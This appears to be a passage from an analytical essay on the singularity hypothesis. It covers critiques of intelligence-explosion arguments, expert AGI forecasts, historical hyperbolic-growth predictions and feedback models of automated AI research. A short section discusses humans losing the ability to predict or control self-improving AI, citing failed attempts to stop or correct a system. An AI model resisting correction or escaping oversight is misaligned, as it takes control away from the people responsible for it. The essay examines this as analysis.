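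Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that Turing could design a computer, while an average person with only slightly less design ability would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since there were surely people more intelligent than Turing who could not have done his work. He also argues that if Turing could design a computer and the average person could not, the difference in their ability may not have been small. Thorstad seems right on all three points, and a single example cannot support a rule that must hold for dozens of rounds.

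His positive case begins with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the slow fish are caught first. One of his examples is the research on chips by Bloom and colleagues. In medicine, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In farming, rich countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Using machines as researchers would not make new ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher.

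A defender can accept all of these figures. Chip companies made up for the decline in output per researcher by hiring more researchers. The supply of people is limited, but anyone with enough computers can copy an AI researcher. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and falling output per researcher is not enough to show whether it does. Thorstad mentions that some models of runaway growth already include this decline.

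Bottlenecks are a harder problem. If nine-tenths of the work in a process can become faster without limit and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become only ten times faster. Improving AI requires mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity, and it would be surprising if all of these sped up a thousandfold together. The best reply is probably that the limit can rise. If only a hundredth of the original work cannot be sped up, the limit is a hundredfold. Even a tenfold gain would fit a decade of AI research into a year, which some people would call a singularity, although it falls far short of the growth Thorstad has in mind.

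He adds that physical limits end most periods of rapid growth. Some transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and packing them more tightly creates heat that is hard to remove. Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist but sees little reason to think that human brains are near them, since it would be odd if evolution had recently reached the highest possible intelligence. That is a fair answer about the limits themselves, but it doesn't establish how quickly intelligence could approach them.

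One of Thorstad's objections is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly.

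But growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. Chalmers had noticed that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. Neither scale is the true one, so a defender of the argument has to name a measure that matters in practice. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure that grew exponentially. Researchers have since proposed the length of task that an AI system can complete, which has grown exponentially for several years but doesn't measure the ability to design better AI.

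The dispute arises partly because the two sides assume different paces. Thorstad's objections are strongest against an explosion that takes months and continues through many orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". Chalmers allows decades for each stage, and adds that a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects if it came with a large gain in speed. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but his arguments support only the weaker claim that its defenders have not shown it to be true.

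### AGI, a closed loop and the loss of control

Human-level machines, self-improvement and an unpredictable future are separate thresholds, and any of them could come without the others. Good, Vinge and Chalmers all connect the three, and readers can easily treat them as a single event.

Whether a system has reached AGI depends on what it can do, and people can test for that, at least roughly. Reaching AGI doesn't guarantee self-improvement. Chalmers's "AI" is as intelligent as an average human, who can't improve an AI system. A machine at that level might be valuable in offices and shops but contribute nothing to building the next machine. Running it might also cost more than employing the people it could replace.

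The self-improvement loop closes when AI can carry out every step needed to produce a better AI without waiting for people. Chalmers points out that in principle this could start below the human level, with a system that is poor at most things but good at improving itself. The loop could therefore close before anyone reaches AGI.

It is also hard to say when a loop counts as closed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes six levels of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that over 90% of its AI research and development is at or above the level at which "AI collaborates". That might count as a closed loop under a generous definition, but not under a strict one, because collaboration still involves people. The same paper finds that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of research, such as writing code and filtering training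 data, but a complete loop also includes choosing the problems and judging the results.

Losing the ability to predict or control machines concerns the relation between people and machines. This threshold has two parts, because prediction and control are separate abilities. The owner of a chess program can switch it off without being able to predict its moves, and astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it. Good's remark about a docile machine concerns control, and Vinge's opaque wall concerns prediction. People could lose control without AGI or a closed loop if they came to depend on many limited systems whose combined behaviour nobody understood. They could also keep control of a closed loop by inspecting every new system before it started work on the next, although this would slow the whole process down.

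Each threshold also requires different evidence. Good scores across many tasks are relevant to AGI. Evidence for the loop would be research that continues at full speed without human researchers. Lost control might show in failed attempts to stop or correct a system. Lost predictability is the hardest to recognise, because technology forecasts have long been unreliable, usually for ordinary reasons.

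### Four possible futures

The table gives a scenario for each combination of the broad and the AI singularity.

| Broad singularity? | AI singularity? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A laboratory automates its AI research. The resulting systems go on to design better chips, robots, medicines and power plants, each of which speeds up work on the rest. |
| Yes | No | Biologists learn to raise human intelligence safely. A far larger number of first-rate scientists speeds up medicine, energy and manufacturing together, while AI remains a tool that people design. |
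| No | Yes | AI systems that improve their successors overtake people at programming, finance, persuasion and strategy, and politics and office life change beyond recognition. New drugs still need years of trials and power plants years of construction, so most technology advances at its old pace. |
| No | No | Chip performance levels off because nobody can manage the complexity of the designs. Powerful computers are everywhere, but none of them can design a better one. |

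The second scenario uses Vinge's biological route, and he would have called it a singularity. It would probably be slow. Children take about twenty years to become scientists, so a few rounds of biological improvement would take decades, unless the improvements worked on adults.

The third is an extreme case of what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, in which one ability explodes and most others do not. It seems unlikely to be permanent, since systems that good at strategy would presumably find ways to shorten drug trials or speed up construction, even if they could not remove every delay. But it is quite easy to imagine it lasting some years, because software changes faster than hospitals and power grids.

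Vinge described the fourth scenario himself, as what to expect if he was wrong. He thought people would probably see it as a golden age, and that it would also be "an end of progress".

### How far the definition moves the date

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some of them gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

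The 69-year gap between these dates is strange because the two definitions require nearly the same thing. An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation is left, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The time employers would need to buy the machines doesn't explain the gap. The earlier survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when dating high-level machine intelligence, and full automation likewise depends on what people could build.

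Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" makes them think of something like an exam question. Whatever the reason, the gap reflects how people respond to a description more than any real interval between two events. It is also much smaller at the early end, where the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

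The answers also change over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent forecast, from a survey in April and May 2026. The panel included experts (such as AI scientists, industry leaders and economists) and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

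That assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. The median estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would expect it to reach 50% some years later.

The next table sets these forecasts beside those of Kurzweil and Vinge.

| Forecast | Key condition | Date |
|---|---|---|
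| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence exists, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, AI | Machines reach the human level | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, singularity | One year's new machines have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains | 2045 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same "for any occupation" | 50% by 2116 |
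| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts), if before 2100 |

Definitions don't explain all of the differences between the forecast dates. The AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence includes physical work, which should make it harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet its date is no later than the one experts gave in 2026. These forecasts came from different people in different years. The two AI Impacts questions make a better comparison because they come from the same survey, and their dates are still 69 years apart.

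Almost everything in the table concerns what machines will be able to do. None of these forecasts gives a date for when the self-improvement loop will close or when humans will lose control, the events that Good's and Vinge's arguments are about. Deriving a date for the singularity from a date for human-level AI also requires a view about what happens in between.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, after the price of computation has continued to fall along its existing trend for another 16 years. Someone who accepted his first date and also believed in a rapid intelligence explosion would have little reason to put the singularity as late as 2045, because the machines could be helping to speed up that trend from 2029.

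## How have earlier attempts to date a take-off turned out?

It is too early to check Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045. Other people have dated a take-off by fitting a curve to history and finding where it ends, and the best-known of those dates, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. That forecast was about world population, but it used an equation that also appears in models of runaway AI.

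### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years. They reasoned that crowding slows growth in most species because the animals compete for food. But people can talk and cooperate, so they thought a larger human population might instead raise everyone's chances of survival.

They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^(1+ε) again, with A as the number of people. Their data put ε at about 1.01, so the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the population. In year t, the number of people is:

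N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. The .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of what happened next.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
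| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | about 27 | 7.9 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. It fell below the prediction only in about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula was also more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low, as the economist Javier Birchenall points out in a *Science* essay quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

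The growth rate stopped rising about thirty years before the change showed in the total population. Under the formula, the rate should have climbed from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in 1977 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper, and was below 1% by the 2020s. The totals still fitted the formula as late as 1990, so a comparison of totals alone would have missed the change.

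### What broke

According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency APA that population growth sped up in recent centuries mainly because death rates fell, especially among children. That source of growth runs out because child mortality can't fall below zero. After that, growth could keep accelerating only if women had ever more children, which biology limits. Women instead had fewer, and Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two.

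Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and estimated that it would have to roughly halve the 1960 birth rate. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly under half its 1960 level, although no central control caused the fall.

How seriously von Foerster meant the date is disputed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that he never believed in it and wanted to show that a population must regulate itself. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes the stir the paper caused in newspapers around the world. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and an early draft in his archive has humanity "choke" to death where the published version has it "squeezed", which suggests some care over the effect. But he also defended the mathematics against critics in *Science*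 and, according to MacEachern, "never broke character".

Even if the date was half a joke, the curve did fit the data well. That gave little protection against a wrong forecast, because the error range of 5.5 years only describes how precisely the data fix the end of a hyperbola, assuming that population follows one. It doesn't allow for the curve being wrong after 1960. The range runs until 2032, but *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the population at around 8.3 billion, and nobody expects the prediction to come true.

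Von Foerster and his colleagues also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. This is true in years, since 70 more years is about 4% of two thousand. But the extrapolation is far larger when measured in doublings, because their formula has population doubling about five times between the year 0 and 1960, then infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gave one more reason for confidence in its forecast. It calculated that, with the population figures of their own day, Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the errors shrink largely because less time remained until the predicted date. The error is about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon. The paper's own ten-year margin in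 1960 was also about a seventh, so its forecast was more precise than Elizabeth's would have been mostly because it was made later.

Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing phase as a law. His example is an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates the growth that followed the invention of farming and expects today's population by the year 1000. He is similarly cautious about AI, saying that present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. His caution is fair, but it doesn't help predict when a phase will end. A sceptic who made the same remark about population in 1960 would have been right, but one who made it in 1860 would have seen growth accelerate for another century.

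### People make ideas, and ideas feed people

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, offered a theory to explain the hyperbola. In his model, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea that one person has, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. For most of history, better technology let more people survive but did not raise living standards for long, so population grew in step with technology. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with ε equal to 1.

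Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years. In Ord's summary, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population at the time. In Kremer's regression, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. Kremer did not use the result to forecast a date, but a population of three billion in 1960, growing under that rule, would reach infinity in the mid-2020s, within a few years of von Foerster's date.

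His second test compares regions instead of fitting a curve over time. When the ice melted at the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated five regions: the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. On the whole, they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and by far the densest population, the Americas came next, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. There are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, but I would still put more weight on this comparison than on the regression.

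Kremer's theory also explains the break. Once incomes rise far enough, people have fewer children, so new ideas no longer lead to more people, even though more people still produce more ideas. The equation has come back in work on AI because better software could in effect supply more researchers without more births. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, observed a month before the predicted doomsday that hyperbolic growth had returned "as a hypothesis about software".

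### Roodman's model of world output

World output kept growing briskly after population growth slowed, so it might be a better quantity to extrapolate. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

Von Foerster's curve is smooth, and the 7% deviations from it have no effect on later growth. In Roodman's model, random events have lasting effects. A plague or a run of inventions changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards. The model therefore produces many possible futures, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than a century or two of steady growth suggests.

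Roodman estimates ε at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. As a rough check, the growth rate on a smooth curve equals 1 divided by the product of ε and the number of years left before the curve ends. If the curve ends in 2047, growth should have been about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth has been about 3%. Roodman found something similar when he compared growth in each period with what the model would have predicted from earlier data alone. Growth was faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and slower in recent decades.

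His date has not failed yet, but the world economy is already well off the path that leads to it. The model allows for bad luck, and the economy could still catch up, but only by growing faster than it ever has.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

All of these fits depend on figures for times when nobody recorded population or output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that these figures can't support the claim that growth accelerated smoothly for thousands of years. Estimates of ancient output mostly come from multiplying estimated population by a guess at income near subsistence, and the population estimates are also partly guesswork. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 0, while modern estimates range from about 150 million to 300 million.

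A model can fit the whole population record closely and still be wrong about the early period, because the modern figures dominate the fit. Kremer's rule, which adds half a percentage point of annual growth per billion people, implies growth of about 0.002% a year in 10,000 BCE, when around four million people were alive. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential, at a rate that works out at about 0.03% a year, or some fifteen times the rate Kremer's rule implies. Both rates are indistinguishable from zero on a chart scaled to include the 2% growth of the 1960s.

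Yakovenko finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 and extrapolates its end to 2030. If that is right, the hyperbola describes roughly 250 years, from 1700 to the 1960s, rather than two thousand.

Garfinkel's alternative is that growth was roughly steady for long periods and jumped once or twice, when farming and then industry arrived. The economist Robin Hanson had fitted such a sequence in 2000, in which the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If growth has always accelerated, we would expect it to keep accelerating, but if it jumped, another jump would need its own cause, and two earlier jumps are hardly enough to predict when it would come. The data from before 1500 seem too poor to choose between the two accounts, which makes the hyperbola much less persuasive.

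### Dates from lists of milestones

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to milestones instead of population or economic data. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he used two lists of turning points since the origin of life, one by the physicist Alexander Panov and one by Modis, which Kurzweil had adopted. A hyperbola fitted each list almost perfectly, with the number of milestones per year equal to about 2 divided by the years remaining until a final date. That date was 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for Modis's.

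Such a formula can be checked against events. If the final date is 2029, milestones on the scale of printing or the steam engine should arrive every five or six years in 2018, every eighteen months in 2026 and every six months in 2028. Believers can point to one or two candidates in AI since 2018, but it is hard to see them coming every eighteen months.

Korotayev reads the final date in the fit as the point where acceleration ends and the pace of change begins to slow. Researchers can therefore interpret the same fit as a sign of either a take-off or a slowdown.

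He was struck by how close his dates were to von Foerster's. The agreement looks less impressive because people who compile such lists include more milestones from near their own time, regardless of what happened in history. Both lists date from the early 2000s, so a fitted end date a few decades later is about what one would expect.

| Forecast | Data | Date of infinity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
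| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population, year 0 to 1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years | Birth rates fell as people grew richer |
| Yakovenko | World population, 10,000 BCE to 2023 | 2030 | Growth has been slowing since the 1960s |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's milestones | 2027 | Someone has to choose the milestones |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's milestones | 2029 | The same |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 (median) | Early figures are guesses, and recent growth is too slow |

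### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, looked instead for signs that an economy should show before a singularity. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. For concreteness, he put the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year.

His tests rest on how easily one thing can replace another. Suppose output Y depends on capital K, which includes computers and software, and labour L:

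Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The constant a sets the importance of capital, and ρ measures how well machines can stand in for workers. If ρ is below zero, a fixed number of workers can produce only up to a certain limit, however many machines there are. If ρ is above zero, there is no such limit, and as machines accumulate, output becomes roughly proportional to their number and nearly all income goes to their owners. Since computers also keep getting cheaper, each year's savings then add more to output than the previous year's, and growth speeds up.

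On the demand side, if people spend a growing share of their money on the things that get cheaper fastest, the fast-improving industries come to dominate the economy and raise its average growth. Nordhaus mostly found instead that spending shifts toward things like health care and education, where productivity rises slowly, which holds average growth back.

Several of his other tests look for acceleration in US data. If a singularity were approaching, productivity and wage growth should be rising, and capital per unit of output should be climbing at an increasing rate. These tests came out negative. Two tests came out positive, because capital's share of national income was rising and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. But both shares were rising so slowly that, on his extrapolation, a singularity would be about a century away, and he concluded that it was not near.

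The results have changed only a little since then. US output per hour grew by just over 1% a year in the 2010s and by about 2% a year in the first half of the 2020s, which only brings growth back to about its post-war average. Labour's share of income has continued to fall slowly, as the theory requires, and building AI data centres should be raising information technology's share of capital. The two tests that were positive therefore look somewhat more positive, but the most important one, accelerating productivity, is still negative.

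These tests have an advantage over a fitted date because they can fail separately, which shows which link is missing. They are also slow, because productivity figures take years to settle and an AI laboratory could speed up its own research a great deal before any effect appeared in the national accounts. A negative result is therefore good evidence that the economy hasn't taken off, but weaker evidence about what is happening inside one industry.

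### When did the Industrial Revolution start?

The attempts described so far all concern a future take-off. Economists have also spent decades trying to date one that certainly happened, with the benefit of hindsight.

The economist Walt Rostow introduced the term "take-off" to the study of economic growth in a 1956 article and developed it in *The Stages of Economic Growth* in 1960. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802. By his definition, a take-off requires investment to rise from about 5% of national income or less to more than 10%. It also requires at least one fast-growing manufacturing industry, which in Britain was cotton, and institutions that let growth spread.

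The investment criterion comes from arithmetic. Rostow assumed that it takes about £3.50 of new capital to add £1 a year to output. Investing 5% of income then raises output by about 1.4% a year, which only keeps up with population growth. Investing 10% raises it by about 2.9% a year, enough to increase income per person. Doubling the investment rate within twenty years would therefore move a country from stagnation to sustained growth.

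Later estimates for Britain did not support this, as they show no sudden doubling of investment in the 1780s or 1790s. According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, investment was about 6% of income in 1760 and about 8% in 1801, and it passed 10% only after Rostow's take-off was over.

Growth also turned out to be slower than people had thought. The standard estimates in the 1960s, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, were that national output grew by about 2.1% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 3.1% between 1801 and 1831. When Crafts and C. Knick Harley restated their own work in 1992, they put these rates at about 1.4% and 1.9%. Population was growing by about 1% a year in the first period, so income per person rose by perhaps a third of a percent a year, a rate at which it takes two centuries to double.

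Much of the disagreement concerns how to add up industries that grew at very different speeds. If cotton makes up 5 units of an economy of 100 and grows tenfold, while everything else grows by a fifth, total output rises to 164, or by 64%. But if the price of cotton fell by four-fifths over the same period, then at the later prices cotton grows from 1 unit to 10 and the rest from 95 to 114, so the total rises by only 29%. Both calculations are correct, so a small industry that grows very fast and becomes very cheap can make the whole economy appear to take off or grow much more slowly, depending on which year's prices are used.

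The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hide how radically some industries and regions changed during the Industrial Revolution. They have a point, but their objection shifts the argument from when growth began to what should count as the revolution, and better data can't settle that.

The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson have since dated the start of growth much earlier in *When Did Growth Begin?*, which covers England from 1250 to 1870. The main difficulty is that wages in this period rose and fell with plagues. After the Black Death there were fewer workers for the same land, so each could earn more, although nobody had become better at farming. Anyone who takes high wages as a sign of progress would mistake this effect of the plague for growth.

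Their solution is to look at wages and population together. As long as technology stays the same, each population size goes with a particular wage, and the economy moves back and forth along the same line as the population shrinks or recovers. If wages are higher than they used to be at the same population, the line has shifted, which means productivity has grown. They find essentially no productivity growth up to 1600 and sustained growth after that.

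A 2021 working paper estimated that productivity grew by about 4% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by about 18% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The published version lowered these estimates to about 2% and 5%. The start date stayed at 1600, but the acceleration in the early nineteenth century, which most resembles a take-off, fell from 14 percentage points a decade to 3. The published paper attributes much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, which had limited what a larger workforce could produce.

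Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, gives another date, about 1700. He assumes that human history had to pass six difficult steps and uses a statistical test to find where the last phase begins. The result depends heavily on the assumption of six steps, so it is weaker evidence than the wage data, but it falls in the same wide range.

Proposed dates now run from 1600 to the 1820s, partly because they mark different changes. Productivity can start to rise long before investment does, and both can rise before ordinary people notice a change in their wages. But the range is wide even for a single measure, and revisions have moved it by decades. David Ricardo, probably the best economist in Britain at the time, published his *Principles* in 1817, fifteen years after Rostow's take-off ended. He expected the scarcity of good land to eventually halt growth.

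## Under what conditions would AI that improves AI run away?

Ricardo expected growth to end because each additional worker would have poorer land to farm. AI research has a similar problem, since researchers find the easy improvements first. But AI that can do research also adds to the research workforce. Whether it runs away depends on whether that workforce grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

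### The feedback model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

For AI, A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

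The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every month. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. So if β is above 0, steady exponential progress needs a growing workforce, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

Now suppose AI does all of the research. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently a company can train new systems, doubling it gives a more capable system instead. One then has to assume that greater capability is worth proportionally more researchers, which is less certain. Either way, E is proportional to A, and substituting this into the equation gives:

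dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation from the first section, with ε equal to λ − β. Growth accelerates toward a singularity if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. If a laboratory permanently doubles its research effort, progress speeds up, then slows again as ideas get harder to find. By the time A returns to its old percentage growth rate, it has doubled r times. Under full automation, every doubling of A also doubles the research effort, so if r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

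Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

Ord also points out that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows without limit but none has to become more intelligent. He considers this something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent.

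### What the estimates of r imply

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply this model to AI research and development in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less, a definition that does not involve infinity.

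They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. They get this figure by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that AI systems read and write) that OpenAI could generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a day's research takes. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing to run than today's systems.

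Their values for λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The 90% intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals extend below 1, so the data in those areas are compatible with a loop that fizzles out.

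To get dates from these values, Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, A has grown 512-fold and its growth rate is more than ten times what it was, so a year of progress at the original rate now takes about five weeks.

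The infinite series adds up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months, after which the formula's output reaches infinity. The 19 months are counted from when AI does all of the research, so they don't give a calendar date. If 4.5 months describes only the pace at the start, growth already speeds up during the first doubling, and Li and colleagues calculate that the output reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

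The end of this schedule is impossible. The twentieth doubling would take about 19 hours and the thirtieth about 78 minutes, but companies currently need months to train a leading AI model. Chan and colleagues accept that the growth model breaks down before it reaches infinity, because some problems must be solved in sequence and computer speed is limited. They also note that economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

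The table shows how much depends on r. It keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Formal infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | 8 years | Never |
| 1 | 100% | 3 years and 4 months | Never |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 2.09 | 47% | 8 months | 8 months |

The top and bottom rows are the two ends of a single 90% interval. Li and colleagues turned this interval into a probability distribution, which gave a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to reach infinity is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long times come from values of r barely above 1. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because they chose the distribution themselves and the interval may be wrong.

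There are also reasons to doubt the central estimate. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's model, because researchers get in one another's way. The value may be this high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates count progress from more chips as progress from researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. If computing power then stayed fixed while AI researchers multiplied, the true r would be lower.

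The same r can also lead to a different date, because r determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and β 0.72, r would still be 1.39, but the blow-up would come after nearly 26 months.

Other simplifications probably make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and treat greater capability as equivalent to having more researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, more capable systems are worth more than the model assumes. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research labour is also crude, because it counts the people who publish papers in each area. If those areas also depend on work in neighbouring fields, the count may grow faster or more slowly than the real workforce. I find it hard to say which of these errors is largest, but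 if r were only 28% lower than 1.39, there would be no explosion.

### The time one round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately helps produce the next. But an AI system can't help with research until somebody has trained and deployed it. Ord therefore adds the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes.

He compares this to a microphone picking up its own signal from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, and the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are too short for most people to notice, so a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. In AI research, a step might last months.

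Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity, although each gain can be small.

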